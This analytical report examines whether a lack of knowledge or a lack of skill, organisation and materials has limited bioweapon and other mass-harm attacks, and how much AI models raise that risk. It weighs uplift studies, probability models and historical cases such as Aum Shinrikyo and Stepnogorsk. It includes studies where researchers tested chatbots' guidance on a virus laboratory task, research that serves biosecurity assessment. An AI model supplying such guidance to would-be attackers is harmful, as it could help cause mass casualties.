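# Knowledge or physical capacity: what limits the misuse of advanced AI, and what limits its benefits

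## What knowledge, skill and physical capacity mean here

The misuse of advanced AI is its deliberate use to do harm, for instance to build a weapon, break into computers or defraud people on a large scale. How much AI raises the risk of mass harm depends on why individuals and small groups have so rarely caused it. Some researchers think this is because few people knew how, and that AI can now supply the missing knowledge. Others think knowledge was never enough, because causing mass harm also takes practical skill, a functioning team, materials and machines. The same disagreement applies to the benefits of AI, because a medicine must be manufactured as well as designed before it can help patients.

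Suppose a person with no scientific training wants to kill many people and has a capable AI model that answers whatever he asks. He can get explanations, summaries of the literature and a written plan. But he has never worked in a laboratory, so he cannot tell whether a procedure is going well. He works alone, so nobody shares the labour or catches his mistakes. He also has no premises, equipment or supplies, and every attempt to get them costs money and may draw attention.

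The example assumes a motive that few people have. US universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The skill to carry out such an attack and the desire to do so seldom occur in the same person. Much of the worry about AI is that it could help people who have the motive gain the skill.

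### Four inputs

The man in the example lacks at least three things, and a full list has four, though this report's title names only knowledge and physical capacity.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and pass on as text, figures or code. Language models work with this kind of knowledge. Even public information can be out of a beginner's reach if he does not know what to search for or which of two conflicting accounts to believe. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told the publication Transformer that getting an assembled answer to a typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

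Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. It can be one person's manual skill and judgement, or it can be shared across a team. Abi Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of pipetting, the routine transfer of small volumes of liquid, which scientists do badly at first and learn through practice. Experts face the same difficulty when they work outside their own lab. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews in which the group that first synthesised poliovirus indicated that repeating the experiment was slow and very challenging, even for virologists who knew the system.

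Organisation is a group's ability to divide work, keep its people and money, and retain what it has learned. Staff in an ordinary laboratory can call a technician when a machine drifts out of calibration, and colleagues can notice when a result looks odd. Olvera points out that people working in secret can't get either kind of help safely.

Physical capacity means the materials, equipment, facilities, energy and labour needed to make or do something in the world. Materials and equipment make up most of what the term covers.

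Of the four inputs to a project, only explicit knowledge belongs entirely to the planning stage. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, diagrams the routes to biological harm, with a line marking where planning turns into physical work. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, calls that crossing "a significant pinch point". The boundaries between the inputs shift, however. A machine that handles liquids reliably replaces a skill with equipment, and an AI model that coaches a beginner through each mistake may convey some of what no manual contains. Sundaram raises both possibilities and leaves open how far they will go. Information-based harm, which is done mainly through computers and communication and includes cyberattack, fraud and manipulation, may require no physical input beyond a computer and a connection.

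### Three kinds of actor, and uplift

A novice is a person without relevant training, who lacks all four inputs. An expert is a trained specialist, who has the explicit knowledge and much of the skill within one specialty but usually lacks a team willing to take part and a place to work unobserved. A state actor is a government programme. It can hire the people and build the facilities, but law, fear of retaliation or lack of military interest may hold it back.

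In economics, a binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of the other inputs changes little. A good chatbot helps novices a great deal if their binding constraint is explicit knowledge, but if it is laboratory skill, the chatbot mostly improves their plans rather than their ability to carry them out.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet or other ordinary resources. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who would have found the textbook anyway. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, compares two scenarios that are identical except that the actor has only a search engine in one and also has a chatbot in the other. AI raises the risk if it raises either the probability of success or the scale of the consequences without lowering the other by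 more. Uplift also varies with the person. Sundaram stresses "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in outside knowledge and use it, which depends on what someone can already do. A single uplift figure for an AI model therefore means little unless the person and the task are specified.

### The chain and the gate

Two simple models describe a project that needs several inputs. In the chain model, the project is a series of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of each step's chance of success. Olvera's example has seven steps with a 50% chance each, so the chance of finishing is 0.5⁷, or 0.78%. If an AI model raises the chance at three of the steps to 90%, the chance of finishing becomes 0.9³ × 0.5⁴, or 4.6%. That is almost six times as high, but the actor would still fail more than 95% of the time.

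Olvera concludes that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low, which is right for one person who tries once, but a government has to consider everyone who might try. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. The same uplift raises that chance from about 15% to about 61%.

In the gate model, success is impossible if any one input is missing. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so if one of them is zero, repeated attempts don't help.

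| Seven steps | One attempt | At least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 0.78% | about 15% |
| Three at 90%, four at 50% | 4.6% | about 61% |
| Six at 90%, one at zero | 0 | 0 |

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a gate. Making the nuclear material took more than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to an article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. According to the same article, repeated government studies concluded that a technically sophisticated terrorist group might well be able to build a crude bomb if it could get that material. On this account, security depends overwhelmingly on guarding the material.

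Other analysts have described the same danger as a chain of steps. According to Kwok, the political scientist John Mueller drew on work by Michael Levi, who counted 20 steps to a terrorist nuclear explosion, with failure at any of them ending the attempt. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the whole attempt has a 12% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the total falls to about one in a million. Nobody has good data on the chance of success at each step, so the conclusion rests largely on a guess, and any error in that guess compounds over the 20 steps.

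Small differences multiply in the same way when the inputs come from an experiment. OpenAI asked 100 people to write answers to five planning tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use a chatbot. Walsh used the accuracy scores as proxies for the chance of success at each of five steps, sampled from them 10,000 times and multiplied across the steps. The estimated overall chance of success was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. The original study found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so this gap could reflect a real effect too small to detect at any one step, or noise magnified by the multiplication. The scores also measured written plans, which Walsh distinguishes from carrying a plan out.

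### Where the two models mislead

The most common error with chains is to treat the steps as independent. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an example from the 2016 American presidential race. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to under 2%. When Trump had passed four, two more stages at 50% implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky's main correction is to multiply conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of passing each stage given that all the earlier ones have been passed. A group that has got through four hard steps has shown that it is competent, has money and has escaped notice, so its chances at the fifth are better than the average group's. In an extreme case,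 half of all groups can pass every step and half can pass none. Each step then has a 50% pass rate, and so does a chain of seven steps.

Attempts are not independent of each other either. A group may learn from a failure, and if experience raises its chance at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60%, its next attempt has a 2.8% chance of success, more than three times that of the first. But a failure also uses up money and nerve, and it may attract the police. To learn, the group must also find out what went wrong, which Olvera thinks people without colleagues or ordinary technical support will often be unable to do. And if 20 groups would all fail for the same reason, the chance that at least one succeeds is little higher than for a single group.

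Chains and gates can also mislead because one actor may skip a step that another needs. A gate that stops a novice does not stop a government with its own production plants, or an employee whose job already gives him access. Walsh cautions that real scenarios need not contain every step in an analyst's chain. Actors also change their plans when a route becomes harder. The US National Academies committee that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment was asked, among other things, to advise on how the method could account for probabilities that change as terrorists, emergency services and health authorities adjust their choices.

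### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain model to compare whether an attack is more likely to come from novices, who are numerous but unskilled, or governments, which are few but capable. Each actor in the model has a "power", which is roughly resources and ability combined. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. If an attack has N independent steps, the expected number of successes from a group is the number of actors in it multiplied by p^N, where p is each actor's chance of passing one step.

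In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at every step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

*Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar general result. If an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source. This result does not by itself show how likely an event is.

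In this model, AI could improve weak actors' chances at each step. In the invented example, raising those chances from 10% to 30%, with all seven steps still in place, increases the weak group's expected successes from 0.001 to 2.2, nearly half the strong group's total. AI could also remove steps, which would shift the danger towards novices even faster. In mid-2024 Walsh judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary.

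Sandberg and Nelson add that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the actor most, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Montague (2023) builds his argument in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* on one such step. He holds that establishing whether a newly designed organism would spread in the outside world is tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, or more. He argues that spread depends mainly on the environment, and that neither better biotechnology nor AI can calculate it from data that nobody has collected. This step makes his chain very nearly a gate, which only well-resourced organisations get through. He acknowledges that the reasoning is theoretical, and the multiple is his own judgement. The argument also covers only new agents. For known ones, he relies on health authorities already understanding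 them.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates how many people have the ability to engineer a virus to start an epidemic, working alone or in very small groups. He puts the number today at 89,000. He then considers future AI systems that coach users in both laboratory work and planning, and that raise the share of science and engineering graduates with the ability from about 1% to about 11%. The number of capable people rises to 981,000. Hardly any of them would try, and he assumes that the less trained are also less inclined to. In this scenario, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

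His 90% ranges are wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% before and 0.6% after. These estimates are structured judgements about a hypothetical AI system, so they cannot establish that AI will produce the ten-point rise in ability the scenario depends on. They do indicate that a modest gain for a very large group of partly trained people can matter more than a large gain for a few thousand specialists.

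### Four views

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, represents the view that missing knowledge has been the main safeguard. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he warns that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Olvera and others reply that most of the protection comes from the need for skill, organisation and materials, and that a chatbot supplies little of any of them. A related argument is that AI will advance faster at work done on computers than at manufacturing, so information-based harm may arrive before material abundance, meaning plentiful and cheap physical goods and services such as energy, housing and medicines. Still others expect the physical limits to be overcome soon by an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more factories and robots.

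## The view that missing knowledge has been the main safeguard

The fullest statement of this view is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Amodei assumes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Only a few highly trained people have had the ability, and he thinks they are less likely than most to have the motive. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who might commit a school shooting has the motive but probably could not make a biological weapon.

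Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent. An Aum member who had studied virology at Kyoto University tried to produce biological weapons, but according to Amodei he lacked the expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI could give a virologist's ability to almost anyone, including loners.

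How much an AI model could add to the danger depends on how ability and motive are related. Suppose a country of 100 million adults has 100,000 people who could make a dangerous pathogen and 1,000 people who want to kill on a large scale. If ability and motive are unrelated, about one person has both. If able people are ten times less likely than others to have the motive, the expected number falls to about 0.1. An AI model that gave the ability to all 1,000 people with the motive would increase the number with both 1,000-fold in the first case and 10,000-fold in the second.

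That link is hard to establish. Righetti's model of epidemic risk assumes nearly the opposite, that less trained people are also less inclined to attack. Amodei himself mentions evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He replies that only capable people succeed at difficult attacks, so successful attackers will look capable whatever the wider pattern. This explains why those who succeeded were well educated, but it does less to explain why terrorists who failed, or who never tried anything difficult, would be too, if they are.

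The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people with the motive may not use the ability. A biological attack could infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it might take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. In the invented example, if only one in 100 of the motivated people had the patience, ten would remain. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists invest time and effort, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and because one successful attack is enough. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when the chances are added up over a few years and millions of people.

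The historical record is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. *Norway's Anders Brevik*, published by the Federation of American Scientists after the 2011 attacks in Norway, reports that only 118 of 98,000 terrorist incidents since 1970 (0.12%) killed more than 100 people. Some of the other attackers presumably wanted to kill more people but could not, while others had no such aim, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

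### Whether words can convey skill

A chatbot that only recited facts would leave the loner with most of his problems. Amodei worries more about a model that interactively guides a person of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months and helps him correct mistakes, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer. For the same reason, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are meant to block extended advice on obscure steps, and Amodei doesn't count it as a serious failure if someone extracts a single fact. Filtering also hinders legitimate science, since much of the knowledge is the same. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information used to make a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon.

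Coaching of this kind can help only if the decisive skills can be at least partly conveyed in words. Brent and McKelvey argue that they can in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND. They think AI companies' safety assessments have been wrongly reassured by the role of tacit knowledge. According to Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who summarises their reasoning in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they define tacit knowledge such that it stops being tacit once somebody articulates it. They therefore break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and consider whether a language model could give useful guidance on each one.

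Brent and McKelvey call their list of things that words can convey "elements of success". In a June 2025 draft, the list included both acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. Including materials makes their argument look broader than it is, because a model can advise someone about obtaining equipment but cannot supply it. The argument is about skill, and it does little to show that physical capacity has become less of a limit.

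Their main counterexample is Anders Breivik, the far-right extremist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. He had "no previous knowledge" of explosives, according to a book review in Times Higher Education (2015), yet he built a working bomb. As Turner describes the case, Breivik had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. He planned the project, obtained what he needed, produced the components and assembled them, solving unexpected problems as he went. He also kept notes, both as a record and as guidance for others. They included mundane advice that an apprentice would normally pick up from a colleague, such as not starting a long stage when tired or hungry.

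Breivik's case refutes the claim that complex technical work always requires a teacher, but we can't infer from it how many untrained people would succeed, because failed attempts seldom leave a detailed diary. He found the knowledge on the ordinary internet more than a decade before chatbots, so he isn't an example of someone whom missing knowledge had stopped. His persistence set him apart. AI would increase the danger mainly by reducing the persistence a project takes, so that people who would have given up after a few failures keep going.

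Brent and McKelvey then tested whether AI models could give the guidance their argument requires. They talked with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a laboratory task with a known virus, a task they consider applicable to other dangerous viruses. They judged the models' instructions and guidance accurate, and concluded that existing models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They called for tests that cover every element of success and apply to skilled people as well as beginners. In the June draft they conceded it might already be too late for such tests to do much good.

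### How much skill is enough

Even if some skills are hard to put into words, a novice may not need them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue this in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from pipetting to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. They arrange laboratory skills on a scale, and they think the most important factors for assessing risk are how long each skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome depends on it.

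| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Routine manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. They say that training material for these skills is easy to find, that a beginner can become competent within weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that the skills are common, they cite an estimated 131,500 US degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who each year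 enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

The scale is a useful correction to the idea of a single barrier. The claim about the simplest route is harder to assess, because defending it fully in public would mean describing the route. The evidence on numbers is also weaker than it looks, because most students have teachers, classmates and maintained equipment, and they work on harmless material. Supervision makes a large difference even to the easiest skills on SecureBio's scale, and the scale gives no separate times for learning the harder ones alone.

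SecureBio's figures also seem to conflict with Amodei's argument. If an attacker needed only foundational skills, and universities teach these to more than 100,000 people a year, then ability would be less rare than Amodei supposes and lack of motive would explain more of the past safety. The two positions are compatible if bench skills are common but few people know how to use them for an attack, or how to recover when something goes wrong. In that case, the scarce input is specialised knowledge, which is what a language model is best placed to supply.

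### Information that was already online

In 2023 and 2024, sceptics objected that a chatbot trained on public text can't add much to a search engine. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes that statement and reaches a similar conclusion about the models then available to the public.

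Amodei answers that the premise was never true, because search engines could find genomes but not certain key steps or a large amount of practical know-how. By the end of 2023, he says, language models already provided more than Google could for some steps. Amodei is a company chief executive judging work that he understandably doesn't publish in detail, so outsiders can give his claim only limited weight.

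The other reply is that a model can assemble public information that a beginner would fail to find and combine, as Götting's comparison of chatbots with search engines suggested. Two sources with identical contents can therefore produce different results. This reply doesn't depend on secret information, and it refutes the claim that public information cannot produce uplift.

The companies' own assessments moved in the same direction. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the models of its time. A later account, the Effective Altruism Forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity*, recounts what followed. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. In May 2025 Anthropic published trials in which people using Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well on relevant tasks, and it applied stricter safeguards to the model. The developers made these measurements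 themselves, and performance on a set of tasks does not measure the chance of making a weapon.

Showing that AI helps attackers more than a search engine does not show that a lack of information held them back. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and could not get them by reading the entire internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* similarly argues that no harm can occur until somebody physically makes and releases something.

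Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical evidence that knowledge was the scarce input, because the cult already had people and money. *ai and cheap weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the cult's failures to a poor understanding of its weapons and suggests that a powerful AI could have supplied the missing expertise. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to use its sarin. Transformer estimates that the attack as originally planned could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands. But poor understanding can come from a lack of facts or a lack of practical experience, and a chatbot supplies facts more easily. The case supports the knowledge view only to the extent that written advice would have prevented Aum's mistakes.

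### Chemistry and living material

Breivik made explosives, so critics can fairly doubt that his success carries over to biology. According to Turner, Brent and McKelvey answer that his operations were easily more complex than the manipulations scientists use when working with animal viruses. If they are right, someone who could teach himself the chemistry could also learn the biology on his own.

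Besides managing a procedure's complexity, a beginner needs to know whether each step has worked. Living material can die or become contaminated while still looking normal to an untrained eye, and the beginner may discover the problem only much later, without knowing which step caused it. A shorter procedure with hidden errors can therefore be harder to learn alone than a longer one with obvious errors. SecureBio's scale partly addresses this difficulty by putting recognition of common failures, which have documented fixes, at weeks to months. Undocumented failures are at the far end of the scale, where learning takes years.

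The reply therefore only partly succeeds. Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can master a dangerous technical process from written sources, but not that he could have done so with a virus. The teenagers who grew gene-edited bacteria are a closer comparison because they worked with living things outside an institution, but bacteria chosen for their ease of use are very different from a dangerous pathogen.

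### Accurate text and completed experiments

Brent and McKelvey showed that models could produce text that knowledgeable readers judged accurate, but their paper does not report a novice following that text. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell good instructions from bad ones, and that even perfect instructions convey only explicit knowledge.

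The quality of a model's advice may depend as much on who asks the questions as on what the model knows. In a 2025 laboratory trial, 153 novices worked with either AI models or the internet alone, and overall success did not differ significantly between the groups. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, particularly in reply to poor questions. Those models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey had judged accurate. The tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but an expert posing as a beginner may well get better guidance than a real beginner would, because the expert asks more precise questions.

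Rodriguez and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion to the sceptics. If bad advice caused many of the failures, then a lack of manual skill did not cause all of them, and better models might help more. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Turner notes in *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) that a model outperformed 94% of experts on one test of troubleshooting in virology. Yet the novices also failed to notice that the advice was wrong, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict. Until the advice is reliably right, users need some expertise to benefit from it safely.

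Amodei says that sceptics retreated to this objection after losing the argument about Google. He replies that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". That would be a serious increase, but a very small chance would still be small after doubling, and the estimate depends on how well the company's tests represent the real task. Automation could also weaken the objection. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments, which reduces the skill its users need. People still built the laboratory, stocked it and dealt with some equipment failures, and Turner says the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous.

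The objection to Brent and McKelvey's conclusion succeeds, because accurate guidance from 2024 models is evidence that knowledge is easier to get but only weak evidence that untrained people can use it. The objection applies less to people with some training. Amodei claims that, without safeguards, models are probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process. A biology graduate who already handles cells competently has even less to learn. Reliable advice on an unfamiliar procedure could remove many of that graduate's remaining obstacles, provided they can get the materials.

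## The view that skill, organisation and materials are the main safeguard

People who study past weapons programmes doubt that one person with a chatbot would make much progress towards a weapon, because even governments with money and trained scientists struggled. Much of their evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked on biological weapons for the United States or the Soviet Union. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes the work as difficult, slow and expensive, with results that rarely matched the spending. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a set of extracts from the book, gives her figures for the five programmes she examined.

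| Programme | Duration | Cost | Result, in her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | about $35 billion | Several working weapons, but engineered pathogens never got past exploratory work |
| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
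| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the weapons programmes she studied had more trouble using materials than getting them. Organisms and laboratory equipment have civilian uses, so she ranks procurement well below skill as an obstacle. Others who share her general view give physical capacity more weight. Olvera stresses premises and equipment. Philip Egert, reviewing her book in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), thought a terrorist group would also need a steady electricity supply for years without anyone noticing. In her reply, published in the same roundtable, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed but pointed out that power shortages had been common in the Soviet Union, which did build weapons.

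### Predictions since the 1980s

She argues against what she calls the "de-skilling" narrative, the belief that new technology is removing the need for expertise. Her 2026 article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, traces it to the 1980s. Since then people have made the same claim about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but no such attack came. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) recalls the prediction and says he had presented the same account of the threat in countless lectures.

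Chatbots prompted the latest round of this debate. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate viruses and outlined a plan. News reports and politicians' warnings followed, although the exercise had tested only planning. Lentzos and colleagues repeated the familiar objection that most of this information was already online, and thought that handling living material was harder.

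In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the belief that bioweapons are easy to make has lasted because analysts carried over their thinking from nuclear weapons. Getting the material is a large part of the difficulty of making a nuclear bomb, so they assumed that a weapon without that obstacle must be easy. The United States also ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and it has no working weapons scientists who could correct the mistake.

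Even experienced weapons scientists can underestimate how much knowledge their work requires. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, an interviewer asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages in order. At each one he thought of something else the group would have to know, and by the end he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. These conversations prove little about how hard the work is, because asking people about difficulties prompts them to name some. But they suggest that experts overlook much of what they know, and so would leave it out of any instructions they wrote.

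### Personal, communal and organisational knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks writers on AI define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that somebody could write down. She distinguishes between knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations.

Personal knowledge comes from years of practice. Biologists sometimes say that cells look happy, but they cannot explain what they mean to someone who has never grown any. Experts may not even know that something they do matters. In the interview she gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Western scientists disbelieved Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire because the figures were so much better than their own. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory how he got such figures. The method used a thread, which he greased with oil from his own skin. The British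 scientists needed about a year to match his results.

The trick can be stated in one sentence, which supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that people can put much of this knowledge into words. But the British scientists still needed a year of practice after learning it. She adds that they might not have persisted if they hadn't first seen somebody succeed.

Communal knowledge belongs to a team whose members each hold only part of it. If the team breaks up, the members keep their own skills, but they tend to lose what they could do together. After the Cold War, many specialists retired from American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the government then struggled to reproduce a foam used in Trident missile warheads. In the 1990s Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley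 at first thought this policy sensible, but the idea of communal knowledge changed her mind. She came to believe that in some institutes the payments preserved the teams, and with them the most dangerous knowledge.

Organisational knowledge consists of an institution's habits and its way of dividing work, which affect whether a technician who has solved a problem ever talks to the colleague who needs the solution. In her view, no individual can possess all three kinds of knowledge, so even an expert working alone lacks much of the knowledge found in a programme.

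Written instructions also leave out the conditions in their author's laboratory. Water, equipment and supplies differ between laboratories, and these differences can affect living material. A Belgian researcher spent about a year learning a technique at the New York laboratory that had synthesised poliovirus. He could do it there but failed when he returned home, and the New York scientists suspected that the water was the cause.

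These gaps make advice hard for a novice to judge. When an experiment fails, he cannot tell whether he made a mistake, the advice was wrong or the local conditions were different. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions a nuclear weapons expert who asked an early version of ChatGPT about his own career. The answer sounded like him and quoted testimony to Congress that he had never given. He spotted the error because he was the subject, but a stranger would have had no reason to suspect it. This part of her argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes. Local conditions are a more lasting problem, since a model can't allow for them unless the user notices and reports them.

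### Stepnogorsk

Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce in quantity. The institute sent the plant about 400 pages of documents and a sample of the agent, but the staff at Stepnogorsk tried for two years and failed. They then asked the designers to come and work alongside them. Even with the designers there, production took another three years, because the process had to suit the plant's equipment, its staff and the local environment. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

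The plant had the agent, state funding and full written instructions, so a lack of materials or explicit knowledge doesn't explain its problems in the first two years. The designers supplied what the documents lacked, which is good evidence that only people can pass on some kinds of knowledge. Their visit didn't solve everything, because most of the five years went on adapting the process, and nobody could have written down the answers beforehand when nobody yet knew them. Secrecy probably slowed this work. Soviet officials avoided direct links between institutes so that few people would understand the whole programme, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames this policy for many of the programme's production problems.

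The implications for AI are less clear. A chatbot can answer questions and suggest reasons for a failure, as the visiting designers could, so it offers more than the 400 pages did. But the designers could see the plant and had made the weapon before. Stepnogorsk is therefore strong evidence that documents alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that coaching from a chatbot would also be insufficient. The plant was also trying to produce on an industrial scale, which a terrorist would not need to do.

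### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum's biological programme is the closest historical case to the threat Amodei describes, because a private group ran it with the aim of killing many people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's chemical and biological work in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. They drew on interviews with members, some of them in prison awaiting execution, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

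Accounts of the cult's resources differ. Olvera says it had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a figure of $10 million, but only for the biological programme, so the two sums are compatible. She also classes the programme's staff as novices, people with a general scientific education but no practical experience of the work. They disagree partly about whether a degree makes someone an expert. On either account, the group had far more money and help than someone working alone would.

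In one attack, Aum members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in the Kameido district of Tokyo, and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to several mistakes, made at different stages, that experienced people would have caught. A reader who has worked with DNA objected in a comment on her essay that Aum was a case of "freakish incompetence" that another group might not repeat.

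The cult's chemists did better, making the sarin that killed people on the Tokyo subway. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when his team first presented its findings that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas trained people can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports the study's conclusion that chemical weapons are the more accessible option for terrorists.

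Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes is useful because they had the same leader, wealth and need for secrecy. Aum's organisation was bad, but it was good enough to produce a nerve agent, so bad organisation alone cannot explain the biological failure. Either living material demanded more skill than chemistry did, or the cult had better chemists than biologists, and one case is not enough to tell which.

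The way Aum Shinrikyo was organised hindered its weapons work. The group punished failure, so staff reported false results. It also lost know-how when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 journal article *Barriers to Bioweapons* concludes that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge in any covert programme. Leaders who fear betrayal also tend to appoint loyal people over competent ones. In the South African programme, for example, a dentist ran one facility for a time.

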